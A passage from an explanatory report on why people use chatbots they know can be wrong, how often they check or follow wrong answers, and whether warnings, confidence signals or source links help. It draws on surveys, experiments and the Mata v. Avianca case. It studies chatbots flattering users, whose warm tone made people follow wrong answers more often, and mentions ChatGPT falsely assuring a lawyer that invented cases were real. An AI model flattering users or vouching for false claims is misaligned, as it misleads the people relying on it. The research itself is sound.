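Speed is the most common major reason people give in the KFF poll, and it ties with wanting additional information as the top reason in the West Health poll. A minority cite cost or access, but that share is much larger among people who struggle to see a doctor. In the KFF poll, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

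If cost strongly drove chatbot use, people without insurance should ask chatbots more often than people with it. KFF found this pattern for mental health, which 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about, compared with 14% of insured adults. Uninsured adults tend to be younger, which may explain part of this gap. KFF found no difference by insurance for physical health. Cost may therefore explain why some people ask a chatbot instead of a doctor, but not much of overall chatbot use.

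Embarrassment also leads people to chatbots outside medicine. CNTI's interviewees liked asking a chatbot things they feared other people would find stupid or boring. One was glad to have Copilot's help with a confusing website because they did not want to admit to a human that they couldn't figure it out.

The West Health poll also provides some of the most direct evidence of knowing use. Of the people who had consulted AI about health in the past month, 34% distrusted the information and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Many of them may have had good reasons to ask, since more than half of recent users were preparing for a doctor's visit or following one up. For people who cannot get an appointment, the alternative to a doubtful answer may be no answer, and learning more about how chatbots fail would not help them see a doctor.

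### The example of Wikipedia

Students were using a source against their teachers' advice long before chatbots. After Wikipedia appeared in 2001, many college teachers banned it, and some of them vandalised its articles to show how easily anyone could add false information, as Inside Higher Ed recalls. Head and Eisenberg surveyed more than 2,300 students on six American campuses in spring 2009 for *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research* (2010). By then 82% used Wikipedia for their coursework, according to Campus Technology's *8 in 10 Students Turn to Wikipedia for Research* (2010).

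Head and Eisenberg attribute Wikipedia's appeal to its "coverage, currency, convenience, and comprehensibility", at a time when students did not always expect credibility. Chatbot users give much the same reasons. Like the CNTI interviewees, the students combined Wikipedia with other sources. *UW study finds Wikipedia first stop for many student researchers* (University of Washington, 2010) reports that more of them used course readings (97%), Google (95%) and scholarly databases (93%) than Wikipedia. One student told the same research group that a professor had called Wikipedia "a great place to start, but a horrible place to end". A smaller survey of 134 students, *How and why do college students use Wikipedia?* (Lim, 2009), likewise found that they tended to use it for background and quick facts.

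The use of Wikipedia supports the premise that people consult sources they know to be unreliable, although students who had heard that it was unreliable did not necessarily believe it. Some may have thought, with some justification, that their teachers were exaggerating. In 2005 the journal Nature found an average of four errors in a Wikipedia entry and three in the corresponding Encyclopædia Britannica entry. For many questions, Wikipedia was nearly as accurate as the source it replaced, so using it despite experts' distrust probably did little harm.

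It would be rash to expect the same of chatbots. Anyone can read a Wikipedia article's edit history and the arguments among its editors, and can correct mistakes for everyone. An Inside Higher Ed essay pointed out soon after ChatGPT's release that a chatbot does not show how it arrives at an answer in this way. Many chatbots now link to their sources, but the links do not show how the model turned those pages into its answer. The essay also describes ChatGPT as a commercial product "geared toward customer satisfaction rather than facts", whereas a nonprofit runs Wikipedia.

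### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation can show when it is sensible to ask a source that errs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the person who asks, acting on a wrong one loses her L, and asking costs c in time, money or embarrassment. If the source is right with probability p and she follows whatever it tells her, a question is worth on average

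pV − (1−p)L − c.

Suppose a right answer gains the user V = 10 and a wrong answer loses her L = 10. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and asking it takes 0.2 units of effort, her expected gain is 9 − 1 − 0.2 = 7.8. If a web search is right 95% of the time but takes 4 units of effort, her expected gain is 9.5 − 0.5 − 4 = 5. She does better with the chatbot, although she knows it is wrong twice as often.

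She can also check the answer before acting on it. Suppose a check takes effort equivalent to a loss of k and catches a share d of the errors. In this model, catching an error saves her the loss L but does not give her the right answer. An answer is wrong with probability 1−p, so a check saves (1−p)dL on average and is worthwhile when this is more than k. If d is 0.8 and k is 2, checking the chatbot saves only 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8, so she should not check.

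If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm instead of 10, as it might when the question is about a drug dose or a visa, the same check saves 8 units and is well worth making.

| | Act on the answer | Check it first |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, L = 10 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Search, L = 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot, L = 100 | −1.2 | 4.8 |
| Search, L = 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When the stakes are low, a person's best option is to ask the chatbot and not check its answer. When the stakes are high, this is the worst of the four options, because it leaves her worse off than if she had never asked. Her best option is then to ask the chatbot and check its answer.

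The model can also test whether knowing the chatbot's error rate would remove the user's reason to ask it. When the stakes are low, the chatbot beats the search as long as its accuracy is above 76%, where both yield 5, so a user who learned that it was right only 80% of the time would have no reason to switch. When the stakes are high and she cannot check the answer, the chatbot has to be right about 91.5% of the time to match the search, so learning that the true figure is 90% should change her mind. Premise 3 therefore doesn't require the user to be mistaken when she asks everyday questions, or serious ones whose answers she can check.

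People can use chatbots sensibly and still end up with more false beliefs, even as they learn more. The low-stakes user who picks the chatbot over search gets 10 wrong answers in 100 questions instead of 5, and accepts this because she values her time. She may use some of the time she saves to ask more questions. With 100 units of effort, she could run 25 searches and get about 24 right answers and one wrong one, or ask a chatbot 500 questions and get 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones.

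### When asking becomes a mistake

People's accounts suggest that many weigh the stakes in roughly this way. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they didn't check answers because they used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks (L is small), or because an extra step would defeat the purpose of a quick tool (k is too high). Those who did check mentioned important topics, work, and the fear of sending a client something wrong. CNTI's interviewees confirmed legal procedures with government sites or law firms, and one who works in law checked case law against books after finding fabrications in a chatbot's answers.

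Someone who weighs the stakes can still use the wrong numbers, most obviously by overestimating p. With L at 100, a user who believes the chatbot is right 99% of the time expects a check to save only 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8, so she skips it. She expects asking the question to be worth 8.7 to her, but it is actually worth −1.2. She knows that chatbots make mistakes but underestimates how often.

Such a belief can come from experience. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they had checked answers at first and stopped as they came to trust the system. Stopping is reasonable if they noticed the errors, but unnoticed errors look like correct answers. In the example, checking is worthwhile only if she thinks that more than 2.5% of answers are wrong (2 ÷ (0.8 × 100)). If 10 of her first 100 answers are wrong and she notices two, she will estimate the error rate at 2% and stop checking.

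People can also overestimate d, the share of errors that their check would catch. Participants in the Northwestern study scanned citations for outlets like CNN, often without clicking. Some called trust "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. Looking at an outlet's name takes almost no effort, but it catches few errors if the answer misreports the article. One CNTI interviewee saw no need to double-check because "you can always double check if you want to". Others trust their own judgement. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that in a KFF survey from May 2026, 56% of people who consult AI about health at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether its health information was true.

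CNTI's interviewees most often checked answers by asking a second chatbot. This works if the two chatbots make different errors. If both rely on the same outdated page, d might be 0.1 instead of 0.8. The check would then save 1 but subtract 2, leaving the user with −2.2 instead of the expected 4.8.

L can be just as hard to judge. In the KFF poll, 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor. The harm a wrong answer could do them depends on whether the symptom is serious, which is what they are trying to find out. Someone who wrongly assumes that it is probably nothing will treat a high-stakes question as a low-stakes one.

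Finally, the loss may fall on someone else. Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm to the user and 90 to other people. If checking takes 2 units of effort and spares her only 0.8 units of harm on average, she has no selfish reason to check, even though checking would spare everyone together 8. An employee who fears looking stupid in front of a client has a reason to take care, because she shares in the client's loss. Someone who repeats a false claim to strangers online may bear none of the loss. Voting is similar because one person's vote affects everyone but rarely changes her own life. One of CNTI's American interviewees had asked ChatGPT whom to vote for.

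### Habit, fluency and flattery

The model assumes that people weigh benefits against drawbacks, and interviews may make them look as if they do. For example, a person who opens ChatGPT out of habit will probably tell a researcher that it is convenient. Other accounts attribute more of this use to habit, to how easy the answers are to read, and to how pleasant the chatbot is.

Some of CNTI's interviewees stayed with one chatbot because they were used to it, had adapted it to their preferences and kept their old conversations there. This is partly habit, but a familiar tool also saves effort. Others kept accounts with several chatbots and, to avoid paying, switched to the next when they ran out of free use.

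The appeal of fluent answers is harder to reconcile with careful weighing. Interviewees seemed to care as much about an answer's layout as its content, and praised the short bullet points, bold type and white space. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), people who trusted AI answers in search results cited speed and convenience, as well as the amount of information that AI draws on. Speed is a good reason to use a source, but it doesn't make the answers more credible. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In another study it reviews, people felt more successful with Bing Chat than with Bing's ordinary search, although they did no better.

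Flattery may have a similar effect. Many of CNTI's interviewees enjoyed the chatbots' upbeat tone, and several liked being told they had asked a great question. An Indian interviewee called the chatbot a "brother" or "guru" because it never lost patience. That patience helps people who would otherwise be too embarrassed to ask. A compliment is pleasant, but it is no reason to trust the answer more.

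Yazan and colleagues tested whether a friendly manner has this effect. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and the help of either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which they had set up to be wrong on three. Participants could consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and hardly on the answer itself. Some always checked, while others never did.

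The second result is weaker evidence against weighing than it seems. Participants received £0.10 for each question they answered, on matters such as which country has the most forest per person, so a wrong answer cost them little. Many people will not check an answer when they have nothing to lose. Those who always checked thought the questions were too difficult for the chatbot. That is a judgement about p, and it was sound, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong. The effect of warmth is harder to explain with the model, because a friendlier tone changes neither the accuracy of an answer nor the effort of checking it.

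Habit, fluency and flattery thus seem to better explain why people believe an answer than why they ask for one. People have practical reasons to ask, and would still have them if chatbots were curt and their answers badly laid out. But a tidy layout and a warm manner can raise a user's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right without making it more likely. She may then weigh the pros and cons sensibly and still skip a check she needed.

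## How often users check answers and follow wrong ones

Skipping a check does no harm if the answer is right. The argument's fourth premise is that people often follow wrong answers and that warnings do little to prevent this. Decades before chatbots, researchers were already studying how people follow autopilots and alarms that are wrong.

### Automation before chatbots

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two opposite mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* is relying on a machine too much, like a pilot who stops watching the instruments because the autopilot is on. *Disuse* is neglecting a machine that would help, like a nurse who mutes an alarm after too many false ones. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for *appropriate reliance*, where people rely on a system as much as its abilities justify.

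Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who saw an algorithm make an error often stopped using it, even when it did better than the human alternative. They called this *algorithm aversion*. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave numerical advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. These findings are compatible because the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm fail. Users who never notice a chatbot's errors don't have that reason to stop using it.

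*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) describes two ways chatbots differ from these older systems. People in the older studies usually accepted or overrode a single recommendation, whereas a chatbot user can rephrase the question, or keep part of the answer and ask for the rest again. People in the older studies also often had no way to check the advice before deciding, while a chatbot user can look a fact up elsewhere or ask the chatbot to explain itself.

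Chatbot users therefore have more chances to catch an error, but asking again, the easiest check, is also the weakest, since the same model may repeat its mistake. An open-ended answer can also contain many claims, and a user may check one and believe the rest. The older research still applies in one important respect: people can match their reliance on a system to its accuracy only if they can judge how accurate it is.

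### Experiments with wrong answers

Researchers who measure how often people follow wrong answers need to know which answers are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) did this with AI advice in general, in an experiment where participants' decisions affected their pay. In uncertain situations, people tended to follow the advice even when it contradicted their own judgement or other information they had, which was often bad for them and for third parties.

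In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues gave people a more everyday task, choosing a car with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. An earlier version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), describes a first experiment in which 90 Americans imagined running a delivery service and decided which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model, GPT-3.5, often wrongly gave the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

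People who used the language model finished faster, made fewer searches and were more satisfied. They chose about as accurately as the search engine group when the model's information was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. They earned a flat $4, however, so a wrong choice did not reduce their pay. Spatharioti and colleagues also did not tell participants what technology was behind the tool, so the experiment is evidence of overreliance but not of people knowingly using an unreliable tool.

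The most detailed figures come from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, which they distinguish from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

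In the first experiment, 121 people solved the problems alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Those with access asked it about just over half of the problems. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. In the third, some received a bonus for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they had got it right.

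| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory, no time limit | 79.8% | 92.7% |
| 2. No time limit | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| 2. Thirty seconds per problem | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| 3. No bonus or feedback | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| 3. Bonus and feedback | 57.7% | 92.2% |

The percentages cover only the problems on which participants asked the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants asked it once or never. People who trusted AI more were more likely to ask and, when they did, more likely to follow a wrong answer.

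The 79.8% figure also overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. On the problems the chatbot got wrong, people with access to it solved 31.5%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, a difference of 14.3 points. But people with access consulted it on only 52.8% of those problems. If it had no effect when they didn't consult it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points when they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So out of every 100 wrong answers people received, they followed about 80, but only about 27 made them miss a problem they would otherwise have solved.

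The chatbot's right answers raised users' scores more than its wrong answers lowered them. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% of the problems it got right. Because it was wrong about half the time, they solved about 51% overall, slightly more than people working alone. Their confidence was also higher, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65, and did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

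### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they immediately learned whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without a bonus or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. This suggests that people can recognise some wrong answers when they have a reason to try. They still followed most of the wrong answers, and solved 45.5% of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong. Each participant also worked on one randomly placed problem without the chatbot, and the group solved 64.2% of these.

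Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so their results cannot show which mattered more. Two other studies looked at money and feedback separately.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of money in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People rarely write about such details online, and the model the researchers used almost always got them wrong. Participants could always say that they did not know. In the first of five experiments, people without AI did so on 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI for advice did so on 6%.

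The fourth experiment had 843 participants. Some of them gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. A message before each question reminded them of this.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said they did not know | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
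| Requests for advice, out of six | – | – | 5.3 | 4.5 |

A ten-cent incentive made people ask for advice slightly less often and get slightly more answers right. Even with the incentive, people who could ask AI rarely admitted ignorance and did worse than those who could not. Someone asking about a drug dose has far more reason to be careful than someone with ten cents at stake. But the small stakes do not explain why AI made such a large difference, since people with and without it faced the same stakes.

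Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, so their greater willingness to answer could still have been sensible delegation to a tool they expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform. In a separate check, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered these questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. The experiment shows that people follow wrong answers they have no means of recognising, but it does not show that they are careless.

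In a study of feedback by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, and in one condition it argued for the wrong answer on every question before the final one.

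Participants learned to distrust a chatbot that had always been wrong only if they were told the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without it, the figures were 48% and 38%. Participants generally relied on the chatbot heavily at first and became more sceptical only when they saw it fail, which fits older findings on both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion.

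The 48% figure probably does not apply to ordinary chatbots, which are not instructed to argue for falsehoods. But feedback may also help less in ordinary life than it did in the study. When an adviser always picks the wrong one of two options, a few corrections reveal the pattern. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten shows no such pattern, and users never discover many of its errors. A voter given the wrong registration deadline finds out when she fails to register, but someone given the wrong date for a battle may never find out.

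These experiments measure how often people follow wrong answers. How often people are misled also depends on how often the answers are wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong and people followed 80% of those, so participants followed a wrong answer in about 40 of every 100 consultations. In Gardner's October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics contained a false or outdated fact. If users followed 80% of those, the figure would be about 11 in 100. The real figure could be lower because voters can look up the answer elsewhere, which participants in most of these experiments were not supposed to do.

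### When people can look things up

Yazan and colleagues let participants use other sources in their experiment with warm and neutral chatbots. For each of the six questions, 82 of the 199 participants (41%) visited at least one website that was not an AI tool, while 63 (32%) never visited one. The other 54 checked some answers but not others.

An average rate of checking can therefore be misleading. An average of 50% could mean that every user checks half of the answers and catches some errors, or that half of the users check every answer while the rest check none and catch no errors.

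Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who tended to consult other AI tools were. One reason the websites didn't help may be that Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, one question was which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has more than any country, but it is a French territory, so the correct answer at the time was Suriname. A voter who looks up a deadline on her state's election website has an easier task. The people who used other AI tools may also have been better at searching, which would explain part of their higher accuracy.

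The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited, so those who checked mostly ran their own searches. Participants probably checked more than they would at home, because the chatbot had a web search button below it and everyone had agreed to install an extension that recorded the pages they opened.

### What conversation logs record

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) avoids an artificial setting by studying 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. Users had shared some of the conversations publicly, and others came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers see them. According to a language model that sorted the messages, 368,644 of them responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and 28.7% of these questioned it. Biswas and Lin count a reply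 as *checking* if it asks for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and as *challenging* if it disputes the answer or proposes a different one.

They label the other 71.3% *accepting*, but this only means that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a registration deadline, finds the same date on the state's website and returns to ask what identification to bring. They would label her *accepting* even though she checked the date. Another user might ask the same follow-up question while privately doubting the date. The logs don't record clicks on links, visits to other websites, or what users believed or did afterwards.

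The logs also leave out the last answer in every conversation, because no message follows it. A person who asks one question, reads the answer and leaves is therefore missing from the data, whether she then checks the answer or acts on it. This could be a common way to look up a fact. People may also be more likely to share conversations in which something went wrong, which would raise the proportion of challenges.

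Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were true. If 14 in 100 answers are wrong and users question 29, they might be questioning all 14 wrong ones or none of them. The 28.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people follow wrong answers. But it does show that users question chatbots fairly often, which is evidence against the idea that they believe whatever they read.

Scepticism varied widely between conversations, as it did between people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Feedback may explain part of this difference, since users can see that code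 doesn't work as soon as they run it.

When users in these logs check an answer, they ask the chatbot that wrote it. The conversation often contained little else they could use to check it. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as invoking research, experts or some other authority, but a small audit suggests that about a third of these flags were wrong. Only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, although the released records may be missing some links that users saw.

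The language model seems to have sorted the replies fairly accurately. One person reviewed 200 replies of each kind and agreed with the model on 89% of those it labelled checking and 92% of those it labelled challenging. Nobody measured how many sceptical replies the model missed.

### Whether trusting people check less

In a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day, Pyae found no sign that those who trusted chatbots more checked their answers less. Of the respondents, 67.3% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, and 36.6% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Pyae concludes that checking may be a routine that frequent users follow whether or not they trust the chatbot.

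Yazan and colleagues found the opposite. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. Their study has the advantage of recording what people did, whereas Pyae relied on self-reports. Most people know they are supposed to check, so some may say they do when they don't. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Someone who usually checks could also have done this at times, so the two surveys do not contradict each other, but neither shows how many answers people check.

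Pyae's correlation of 0.01 is also less certain than it looks. Each attitude was measured with a single question, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, and the data were compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a modest negative one (−0.28). Most participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering, who may have learned to check answers for reasons largely unrelated to trust.

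Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the experiment, when people who checked answers could already have discovered that the chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check. Shaw and Nave's finding that trusting people follow more wrong answers has the same problem in their two experiments without feedback, but it is less severe because participants there had no easy way to find out which answers were wrong.

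Even if people who trust chatbots check answers less, this is a mistake only if they trust chatbots more than the accuracy of the answers justifies. Yazan and colleagues found that high trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They also describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to choose between products. The ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites but did no worse.

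### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot made up are a hard test for the view that people skip checks only when it is sensible. A false citation can lead to a fine, damage the lawyer's reputation and harm the client. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes and almost always reveals whether it exists. Under the model in the previous section, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases should therefore always check.

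The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A federal court in New York sanctioned them in June 2023. But the lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he had not known it could make up cases. If this is true, he did not know the tool was unreliable, and his case illustrates the older worry that people misunderstand what chatbots are.

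He had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Biswas and Lin would have counted this as checking, even though asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer may not reveal an error. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they continued to stand by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

The case received wide publicity, yet other lawyers have filed invented citations since. These later cases are better evidence for the argument, because lawyers who have seen colleagues punished for the same mistake can less easily claim ignorance. But each case supports the premise only if the lawyer knew that the tool could invent citations and used them without checking. A lawyer who signs a brief without realising that an assistant wrote it with a chatbot is instead at fault for failing to supervise the assistant. Others may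 have thought that only ChatGPT carried this risk and that a product made for lawyers was safe.

The number of such cases also cannot show how often lawyers skip the check. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers found and removed from their briefs. The number could be growing because lawyers are becoming more careless, or only because more of them use chatbots and judges and opponents have learned what to look for. The later cases do show that some people fail to check even when the stakes are high, checking is easy and the danger is well known in their profession.

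## Whether warnings and labels protect people who ask

Lawyers who filed invented citations after *Mata v. Avianca* had a colleague's punishment as a warning, but most chatbot users get only a small-print notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The second half of premise 4 is that warnings do little to stop people from following wrong answers.

### Why a doubtful source can still persuade

Older psychology research gives some reason to expect this. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students on three occasions how likely plausible statements were to be true. The students' ratings rose for the statements that were repeated each time, including the false ones. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and treat that ease as a sign of truth.

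A user's caution can fade because people often remember a claim after forgetting where they got it. A voter who half believed the registration deadline a chatbot gave on Monday may remember the date on Friday but not that it came from a chatbot. Repetition can also undo caution by making a claim familiar. This is probably a bigger problem with fake stories in a feed, which people may see many times, but a user who asks a chatbot to confirm its answer may also read the same false claim twice.

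People also keep using information after learning it was wrong, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Warnings can reduce the lasting effect of misinformation but may not remove it, according to a 2010 study by Ecker and colleagues cited in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024).

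### Discrediting AI in advance

*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, on whether lowering trust in AI protects people from a misleading text. Participants read a misleading article written by AI, and some first received a message discrediting AI as a source. The message lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer tested in the first experiment made no difference either.

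In the second experiment, some participants received a correction of the article's content after reading it, which reduced the article's influence. Adding the message about AI removed the influence entirely, so the message may have helped a little, even though its effect alone was too small to detect. The general pattern still supports the premise, since people thought less of the source but kept reasoning with what they had read.

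Corrections worked best in these experiments, but they are hard to provide for a chatbot's answer because usually only the person who asked reads it. They are therefore much better suited to fake articles than to wrong chatbot answers.

The article also influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot claiming to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. An "AI-generated" label therefore seems to have little effect on how persuasive a text is. Labels may matter more for bare facts. Readers can judge an argument partly on its merits, but a date comes with no argument, so they have more reason to consider its source.

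### A general warning beside every answer

Nahar and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a warning modelled on ChatGPT's own. They took questions from a standard test of truthfulness and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each. One was genuine, one contained a subtle fabrication (a "minor hallucination") and one an obvious fabrication (a "major hallucination"). When the question was about the sun's colour in space, the genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination was pale violet and the major one was neon green.

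In January 2024, 419 Americans each rated 18 answers, six of each kind, for accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of the participants saw, with every answer, a notice that the answer might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Kind of answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
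| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning slightly improved people's judgement, lowering their ratings of false answers without significantly changing their ratings of genuine ones. Even with the warning, people on average rated the minor hallucinations slightly above the middle of the scale. The warning also led people to click "dislike" more often but barely changed how often they chose to share an answer.

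The experiment was probably a favourable test for warnings. Two thirds of the answers were false, and many contained something odd, such as a violet sun, that a suspicious reader could notice. The researchers also asked participants to rate the accuracy of every answer. In ordinary use, a voter given the wrong registration deadline sees a plausible date, isn't asked to rate it, and may have stopped noticing the chatbot's warning months ago.

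The ratings of the genuine answers matter because a warning can also make people doubt things that are true. Nahar and colleagues mention one study in which warning labels reduced belief in misinformation and another in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news. Suppose a voter has 100 answers, 14 of them wrong, and a warning makes her disregard one in ten regardless of whether it is right. She will avoid one or two wrong answers and lose eight or nine right ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

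### Signals about a particular answer

A signal that marks only the doubtful answers could avoid this problem. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when phrases like "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such signals. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

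In a June 2025 study, 5,151 American users of generative AI each saw a screenshot of one question with either a correct or an incorrect answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The incorrect answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

Some participants saw only the answer, and some saw icons for its sources. Others saw a signal of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer's accuracy on the five-point scale used in Nahar's experiment.

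Warren and colleagues showed high- and low-confidence signals equally with right and wrong answers, so the signals could hardly have helped people tell the two apart. Answers with a low-confidence signal got an average rating of 3.62, compared with 3.77 for those with a high-confidence signal. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the signals did not help people distinguish them. The experiment shows how strongly people react to a signal, but not how much a reliable signal would help them.

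Among participants who saw a confidence signal, right answers scored only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale. If every right answer had carried a high-confidence signal and every wrong one a low-confidence signal, a rough estimate of the difference is 0.3 points (0.15 + 0.15), which is still small. People might react more strongly to a signal about their own medicine than to one in a screenshot.

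Confidence signals can also mislead people about what the system has done. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A high-confidence signal on a wrong answer would therefore be worse for her than no signal.

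Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators should err on the side of caution. They found that once participants learned whether an answer was right, trust dropped further after a high-confidence signal, and they consider following bad advice worse than ignoring good advice. This caution makes sense for a drug dose, but if chatbots applied it to everything, low-confidence labels would become another small-print disclaimer, appearing on most answers and giving readers little information about any of them.

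Marking doubtful passages within an answer is more specific, but it can also have drawbacks. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In another, answers were easier to check when their parts were coloured according to how factual they were. Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how accurate it is and whether people check the highlighted passages or just reject them.

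### Sources that people can inspect

Links to sources let users check an answer, but they can also make an unchecked answer seem more trustworthy. In Warren's experiment, participants trusted answers with source icons more than answers with a confidence percentage, even though they saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues review, found that adding sources made people more confident. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the answer, though they still followed some wrong answers.

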